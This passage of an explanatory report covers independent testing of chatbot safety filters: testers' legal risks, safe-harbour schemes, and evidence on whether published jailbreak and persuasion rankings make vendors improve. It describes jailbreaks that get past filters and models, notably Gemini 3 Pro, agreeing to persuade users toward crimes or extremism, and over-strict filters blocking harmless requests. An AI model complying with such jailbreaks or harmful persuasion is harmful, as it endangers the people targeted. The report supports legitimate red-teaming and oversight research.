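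In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow the body's testing standard. The antitrust case ended in 2019 without a judgment on whether there had been a boycott. That year, NSS settled with CrowdStrike and withdrew its 2017 rating of CrowdStrike's product. It acknowledged that the test was incomplete and that the product's prevention features had not been properly switched on.

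New York's case against Network Associates concerned customers' freedom to publish, while CrowdStrike's dispute with NSS was largely about whether the test was sound. AI comparisons can be challenged on the same grounds as the NSS test, because chatbots and guardrails also have settings that change their results. A tester who sends each vendor its results before publication may learn early that a setting was wrong, though this also gives the vendor time to object or go to court.

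### Visa bans and deportation

Besides legal claims over contracts or hacking, researchers who aren't US citizens risk immigration penalties. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. Ahmed is British but lives in Washington as a permanent resident. Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that a judge temporarily blocked his detention two days after the bans.

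The government accused the five of working to censor speech or to burden US technology companies with regulation. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's challenge on 8 September 2026, according to Singh and Raymond (2026) in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*. Preska wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling left the court without power to hear them. The order against detention was to stay in force for another five business days, or until about 15 September. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) says the centre asked Preska to extend it. The ruling did not decide whether the government may deport a researcher over this kind of work.

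A second case challenges the wider policy. The Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* describes a suit filed in March 2026 on behalf of an association of researchers. The suit alleges that the policy punishes people for their perceived views and has led some researchers to cut back their work or withdraw from public advocacy. According to the court's opinion, *CITR v Rubio* (2026), the association claims that a visa policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on subjects such as misinformation, content moderation and "trust and safety". On 14 July the court suspended the policy while the case continues, and the association has asked the court to clarify the order.

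The visa bans came three months before CCDH's study of chatbots and violence, so they weren't a response to it. But the jobs the policy allegedly targets overlap with the work of comparing safety filters, and a foreign researcher may reasonably consider that before publishing criticism of a US company.

### Images that testers may not generate

A ranking of image generators would ideally include whether they refuse to produce child sexual abuse material. An outside tester can't safely measure this, because a single failure by the filter could put an illegal image on the tester's computer.

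US federal law bans knowingly producing or possessing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. There is no general exemption for research. Someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them may have a defence to a possession charge, but testers can't rely on this for systematic testing. The Constitution protects some entirely artificial images, but not obscene ones, and a tester can't know in advance which kind a model will produce. In the EU, testers have to check national law, because a 2011 directive left member states some discretion over fully artificial images.

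In Britain, the risk of criminal liability also kept AI developers from testing whether their own systems would create child sexual abuse images, according to *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) by CARE, a campaign group. CARE cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity licensed to search for this material online, showing that AI-generated material had doubled in a year.

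The government therefore proposed a defence for "authorised testers", who could come from the technology industry or child protection charities. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) shows that the defence was also meant to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson, a Home Office minister, described it to the House of Lords as a defence for authorised persons who test and investigate technologies (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

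The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect. But the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) shows that at least one section applied as soon as the bill became law, so the starting date can differ between provisions. Before generating anything, a tester would need to confirm that the defence is in force and that the government has authorised them, because good intentions alone don't protect a researcher.

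The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse images, according to the government's factsheet. Testers should therefore get legal advice before collecting such models for comparison.

Researchers can sometimes study harmful outputs without sending prompts. CCDH estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. It based the estimate on a sample of images Grok had already made for users. This method measures harm on a real service, but it can't show how two vendors' filters would respond to the same request. Researchers also still have to avoid downloading illegal images.

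Text is less restricted but still carries some legal risk. In the UK, it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and this could include a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb. Academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses, so a university team that documents its purpose is better placed to claim one than a hobbyist who runs the same test.

### What a safe harbour covers

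A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from bans, lawsuits or prosecution. Existing ones differ in who qualifies and which risks they remove.

| Protection | Who qualifies | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' disclosure policies | People who report flaws under the company's rules | Usually a promise not to sue | Often limited to conventional security flaws |
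| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Testers of companies that adopt it | Authorisation for good-faith AI research | Companies that haven't adopted it |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators of signatories' most capable models | A promise not to retaliate | Testers outside its conditions |
| EU Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines | No permission to attack a filter |
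| UK testing defence | People the government authorises | Protection from certain criminal charges | Contract claims and account bans |

Conventional security researchers have the most experience with companies' promises not to take legal action. A company typically makes this promise on the condition that the researcher follows its rules, avoids harming users and gives it time to fix the flaw. This works well for a bug that exposes passwords. But a tester who finds that one chatbot refuses 60% of dangerous requests and another refuses 90% has no single bug to report, and may want to publish the comparison before either company changes anything.

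HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised, agrees not to sue over it, and waives conflicting parts of its terms. The statement covers only systems that the adopting company controls. A tester comparing chatbots from four vendors would be protected for the whole comparison only if all four had adopted the statement.

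The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed promise from leading developers. The code, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Companies also commit not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or published findings, either legally or by technical means such as account bans.

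To qualify for protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta declined. The code describes evaluators whom companies assess and admit, so it may not protect someone who tests covertly without applying for access first.

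Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society. Researchers need a research affiliation and must be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude most of the security companies that publish rankings. The data could show how often a filter blocks real users, which researchers can't measure by sending their own prompts. The rules cover a chatbot only if it is part of a service that the European Commission has designated. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

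The US has no comparable law. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have protected researchers who collect data from large platforms, but it was designed mainly for social media, and the versions introduced in the Senate in 2022 and 2023 didn't pass. If the current proceeding leads to a copyright exemption for AI research, the exemption would remove only the claim under section 1201.

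Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account bans. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics. This would also suit covert tests better than the EU code does. In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea of a safe harbour.

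## Whether published comparisons change what companies do

Most people who publish a ranking of safety filters want the companies at the bottom to improve. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI hopes to make security "a race worth winning". The best evidence that published comparisons can lead to improvement comes from face-analysis software. When researchers retested software from three companies criticised in a 2018 audit, it made far fewer errors than before, while software from two companies the audit had left out made many.

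The evidence for chatbot filters is much weaker. In a retest after one published test, newer models from two vendors did better and a third vendor's did worse. The retest can't separate the effect of publication from the other pressures on those companies.

### Five kinds of response

A company can respond to a bad result in at least five ways, and only the last makes its users safer in general.

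| Response | What an outsider sees | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No reply to the tester or the press | Whether the company is working on a fix |
| Dispute | An objection to the method | Whether the company changes anything anyway |
| Promise | A statement that the product has improved or will improve | Whether this is true |
| Repair of the reported examples | The published prompts stop working | Whether reworded prompts still work |
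| Improvement on unseen tests | Fewer failures on new prompts | What caused the improvement |

The replies to FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026 were of the first three kinds. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Shah also said Google was constantly improving its safeguards, a claim too vague to check. Anthropic attributed its good result to its "sustained investment". OpenAI and SpaceXAI, one of which had tied for first place while the other had come last, didn't answer a reporter's request for comment.

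OpenAI disputed the study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, while several other companies reported fixes. The researchers published the study at least two months after they finished testing, so the companies had time to change their products for other reasons. A fix made in those months may be real, but it can't be a response to the published ranking. To check whether a reported fix is real, someone would have to rerun the 18 scenarios and also try new ones.

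It can be hard to tell whether a company has fixed even a single reported example. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a jailbreak that the security company Mindgard first found in ChatGPT and later used on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said the prompt could still work after several attempts. Both accounts could be accurate, since a jailbreak that works on one try in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios.

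### Three companies named and two left out

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, that classify people in photographs as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by gender and skin type. Each service misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but at least 20% of the darker-skinned women.

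In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
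| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Microsoft publicly described changes to its training data and its testing. A company's own test can show much more improvement than an outsider's. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own test of its new service, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. The two tests may have used different photographs or a different minimum confidence score for counting a guess.

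Amazon and Kairos are nearly a comparison group. If general progress in the technology had caused the whole improvement, these two should have benefited as well. The usual way to estimate the effect of publication would be:

effect = (change at the named companies) − (change at the unnamed companies)

The average error rate for darker-skinned women at the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. The researchers can't calculate the change at the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, because they have only 2018 results for them, which averaged 26.9%. If those two had also started at 30%, they would have improved by 3.1 points, and the estimated effect of being named would be a reduction of 19.4 points. For the effect to be zero, they would have had to start at 49.4%, about the error rate of random guessing. The named companies therefore almost certainly improved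 more than the unnamed ones.

This still doesn't prove that publication was the reason. Nobody assigned the companies to the two groups at random, and the named ones may have had stronger research teams or upgrades already planned. With only five companies, all three named ones would come out ahead of both unnamed ones one time in ten even if naming made no difference. IBM's lead over Kairos is particularly weak evidence because it is 5.5 points on 271 photographs of darker-skinned women, or about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the results as separate samples.

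The comparison group was also under pressure, because civil liberties groups spent the summer of 2018 criticising Amazon for selling face recognition to the police. This would tend to hide an effect of publication, since Amazon had other reasons to improve.

### New photographs and a new task

The named companies could have tuned their software to the original photographs, which the retest reused. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) partly checks for this with an October 2019 test of software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities. By then, public audits had included Microsoft and Amazon but not Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned men and women).

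| Company | First public audit | Gap when guessing gender | Gap when guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2018 | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 2019 | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | None | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's result is probably the most persuasive in this line of research. In August 2018, its service misidentified the gender of nearly a third of darker-skinned women. After Raji and Buolamwini published that figure, Amazon released a new version that had almost no accuracy gap between men and women when tested on a different collection of photographs. Clarifai, which no one had publicly criticised, still had a gap of 19 percentage points.

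The two tests aren't fully comparable, though. Photographs of celebrities may be easier than those of politicians. All three companies also sell software that recognises celebrities, so they may have trained on pictures of the same people.

The age results are less encouraging, with gaps of about 29 points at Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks on which they have been publicly tested. The gaps would fit that explanation, but the evidence is weak. There are no earlier figures for age, so these gaps may have shrunk too. Guessing age was the hardest task for all three services, and Clarifai, which had not been publicly criticized, had the smallest gap. Each group contained only 20 people.

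A chatbot vendor that does badly on a published test of chemical weapons questions might strengthen its filter for those questions but not its filter for explosives. A later test on chemical weapons would then exaggerate how much safer the product had become.

### A persuasion test, repeated after six months

FAR.AI has rerun one of its published tests on newer chatbots. In August 2025 it measured whether models would try to persuade a simulated user of claims ranging from "cake is better than pie" to arguments for joining a terrorist group. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

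FAR.AI sent the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it reported that the companies' current models made attempts far less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. It also said its disclosure had led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI talks to these companies directly, so it may well know what prompted the fixes. But it also uses the newsletter to ask for donations, which gives it a reason to emphasise its influence.

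*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's retest of the next generation of models in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost no clearly harmful persuasion. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue against human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every harmful request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

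How much worse Gemini became depends partly on how long it was set to reason. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length, which is lower than the older model's 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings. Google's safety report also recorded a greater tendency to manipulate in Gemini 3 Pro, so the decline probably isn't due only to FAR.AI's method.

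All three companies received the same warning, so the warning alone can't explain why two improved and one got worse. Kowal and colleagues also found that Gemini's results went up and down with each release over the previous year. The earlier improvement in Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been a deliberate fix that Google didn't carry over to the next model, or one of these fluctuations.

The results for GPT and Claude held across two generations, which is consistent with a lasting improvement. But FAR.AI had published the test's code, so the companies could have trained their models on similar requests. A retest with new topics and a different format would show how far the improvement extends.

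### Two versions of Grok before the ranking appeared

FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, which was no better in the other four areas. The public leaderboard can't have caused any of these differences, because Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, and FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on 29 July. If FAR.AI had launched it between the two tests, many readers would have credited it with the improvement in biology.

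FAR.AI's results probably didn't cause the jump in Grok 4.3's score on F5's index between July and August, though they came out at the same time. FAR.AI ranked Grok 4.5, which was at the bottom of F5's August list. A company reacting to a bad ranking would presumably start by improving the model that was ranked.

It may also be too early to see an effect. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added similar layers to its ChatGPT Agent that July. If Google and SpaceXAI started a similar effort in response to the leaderboard, the full results might not appear until the second half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI began this work long before the leaderboard existed, so companies have other reasons to invest in filters.

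### Other reasons for a better score

Regulators, courts and journalists put pressure on AI companies at the same time as testers do. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports. A lawsuit alleges that Grok created sexual deepfakes of children. Anthropic fixed a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 just after the US government had forced the model off the market, which is far stronger pressure than a low ranking in a published comparison. General progress matters too, because a model that understands requests better may also recognise harmful ones better.

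A vendor can appear to improve when its filter hasn't changed. Suppose ten filters each block 85% of harmful prompts in the long run, and a tester sends 50 prompts to each. By chance alone, the worst of the ten will typically score about 77%. If the tester criticises that vendor and then repeats the test with new prompts, the unchanged filter's expected score is 85%, an apparent improvement of about eight points. This effect, called regression to the mean, is most misleading when a follow-up covers only the worst performers.

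The same pressures can also hide a real effect. If a new law makes every company improve at once, the companies in a ranking will look no different from the others, even if the ranking made them act sooner.

### Known problems left alone

Companies sometimes fail to make even the easiest repair, which is to block a jailbreak that is already public. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the company could have tested for it before release. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found the leading chatbots still vulnerable to months-old techniques.

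Policy reviews have also found little change. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, recommended better safeguards for businesses that build on other companies' models. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reports that six months later, none of the six developers reviewed (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) had made the recommended changes. But the original report made recommendations instead of ranking companies by test results, so it put less pressure on any one of them. Six months is also a short time to change a policy for every business customer.

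The most troubling counter-evidence comes from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies from A to F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Repeated public grading evidently hadn't been enough to make the companies keep those promises.

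However, the index relies mostly on companies' policies and disclosures, and a company can weaken a pledge while strengthening its filters. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI did well in FAR.AI's test but badly on their pledges. The companies might have weakened their pledges further without the index.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence, he said that five of the nine companies had completed the institute's survey, after showing almost no interest at first. This suggests that companies care about their grade, but answering a survey doesn't make a chatbot safer. It may raise the grade, though, since the three companies that failed overall (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were all among the four that hadn't responded. Mistral argued that the index penalises companies that let customers download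 a model and add their own safety controls.

### Whether the names matter

A ranking can lead a company's customers, investors, rivals and regulators to put pressure on it, but most of them need to know which company did badly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that publishing results stops companies from hiding bad ones and gives them a reason to behave better. It cites the drug company SuperGen, whose share price plummeted after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that the company had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was.

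Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and the Government Accountability Office removed most of this pressure by withholding the companies' names from their comparisons. A journalist, for instance, could not tell which company to ask about a given result.

Private warnings sometimes lead companies to fix problems. FAR.AI got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards in a test, and its newsletter reports that OpenAI fixed the weakness before launch. OpenAI had worked with FAR.AI on the test, so it wanted to know about such problems. A company that doesn't want to know is less likely to act on a private email, and naming it publicly probably matters more.

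The face-analysis research can't show how much publicly naming the companies influenced what they did, because Buolamwini and Gebru also gave them the results privately before publication. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of different kinds of audit, found that journalists' audits had the most impact, which fits the idea that publicity helps. But journalists also tend to choose subjects that are likely to provoke a strong reaction, which might explain the greater impact.

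Testers can hide company names during a test and publish them afterwards. Gray Swan does this in its public contests, where participants attack models without knowing which company made them, so they can't put extra effort into breaking a model from a company they dislike. Testers can also publish names and scores while keeping dangerous details private. *Outsider Oversight* similarly recommends that auditors register every result and make at least a summary available, either to everyone or to vetted people.

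### Rankings that reward the wrong change

The easiest way for a company to do better in a ranking may be to make its filter stricter. In a ranking based only on harmful requests, the vendor of Filter X from the first section would gain 15 points by switching to the strict setting, but the filter would then block 30% of harmless requests instead of 5%.

Artificial Analysis discourages this by including harmless requests in its Safety Index, but the switch would still raise Filter X's combined score if refusals of harmful requests made up more than 62.5% of the score's weighting.

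A vendor can also tune its filter to the test, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. FAR.AI, however, has published descriptions of the types of attack it uses, as part of a "Minimal Standard" that it wants every developer to meet. Tuning to that standard could make a product harder to misuse, because the attacks are adapted from techniques that criminals can find online, but the vendor would have to defend against the techniques in general and not just block FAR.AI's exact wording.

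### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of publication by choosing at random when each company's results come out. Suppose they test 12 companies on the same day, privately tell each one its own results, and randomly divide the companies into four groups of three. They publish the first group's results, with names, immediately, the second group's after six months, the third's after 12 and the fourth's after 18. They retest all 12 companies every six months.

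The vendors whose results had not yet been published would show how much filters improve anyway because of new laws, lawsuits and better technology. Every vendor would have received the same private warning, so any extra improvement among those whose results were published first would be due to public naming.

Each test would need four sets of requests. The researchers would publish one set with the results and hold back another on the same topics. A third set, also private, would cover topics absent from the published results, and a fourth would contain harmless requests. The table gives invented results from six months after the first publication, for the first group of vendors and for those still waiting.

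| Requests | Named vendors: before and after | Waiting vendors: before and after | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, harmful requests answered | 40% → 10% | 40% → 34% | −24 points |
| Private, same topics, harmful requests answered | 40% → 28% | 40% → 34% | −6 points |
| Private, other topics, harmful requests answered | 40% → 34% | 40% → 34% | None |
| Harmless requests blocked | 10% → 16% | 10% → 11% | +5 points |

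In this example, naming vendors mostly led them to fix their filters' failures on the published prompts. It also made the filters slightly better on similar requests, but not on other topics, and made them block more harmless requests. A tester who repeated only the published prompts would have reported that the failure rate fell by three-quarters.

Each vendor in the study would count as one observation, however many prompts it receives, so 12 vendors could reveal only a fairly large effect. The researchers could get more information from the same vendors by also randomising which topic they publish first for each, such as explosives for one vendor and chemicals for another. But a vendor that improves its whole filter after criticism about explosives would do better on chemicals too, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it is.

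Vendors would also read about their rivals, so a company in the fourth group might start improving its filter as soon as it saw the first group's bad headlines. The study would then measure only the additional effect of a company being named itself. Keeping the publication dates secret would at least stop vendors from preparing for a known deadline.

As with any repeated ranking, the researchers would also need to replace the private prompts between tests and check that the judge hadn't changed.

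Groups such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan already test new models regularly, so they could run much of this study by changing when they publish. One drawback is that buyers would have to wait up to 18 months for some vendors' results. If a test revealed a flaw that the public needed to know about at once, the researchers would have to publish early and exclude that vendor from the comparison from then on.
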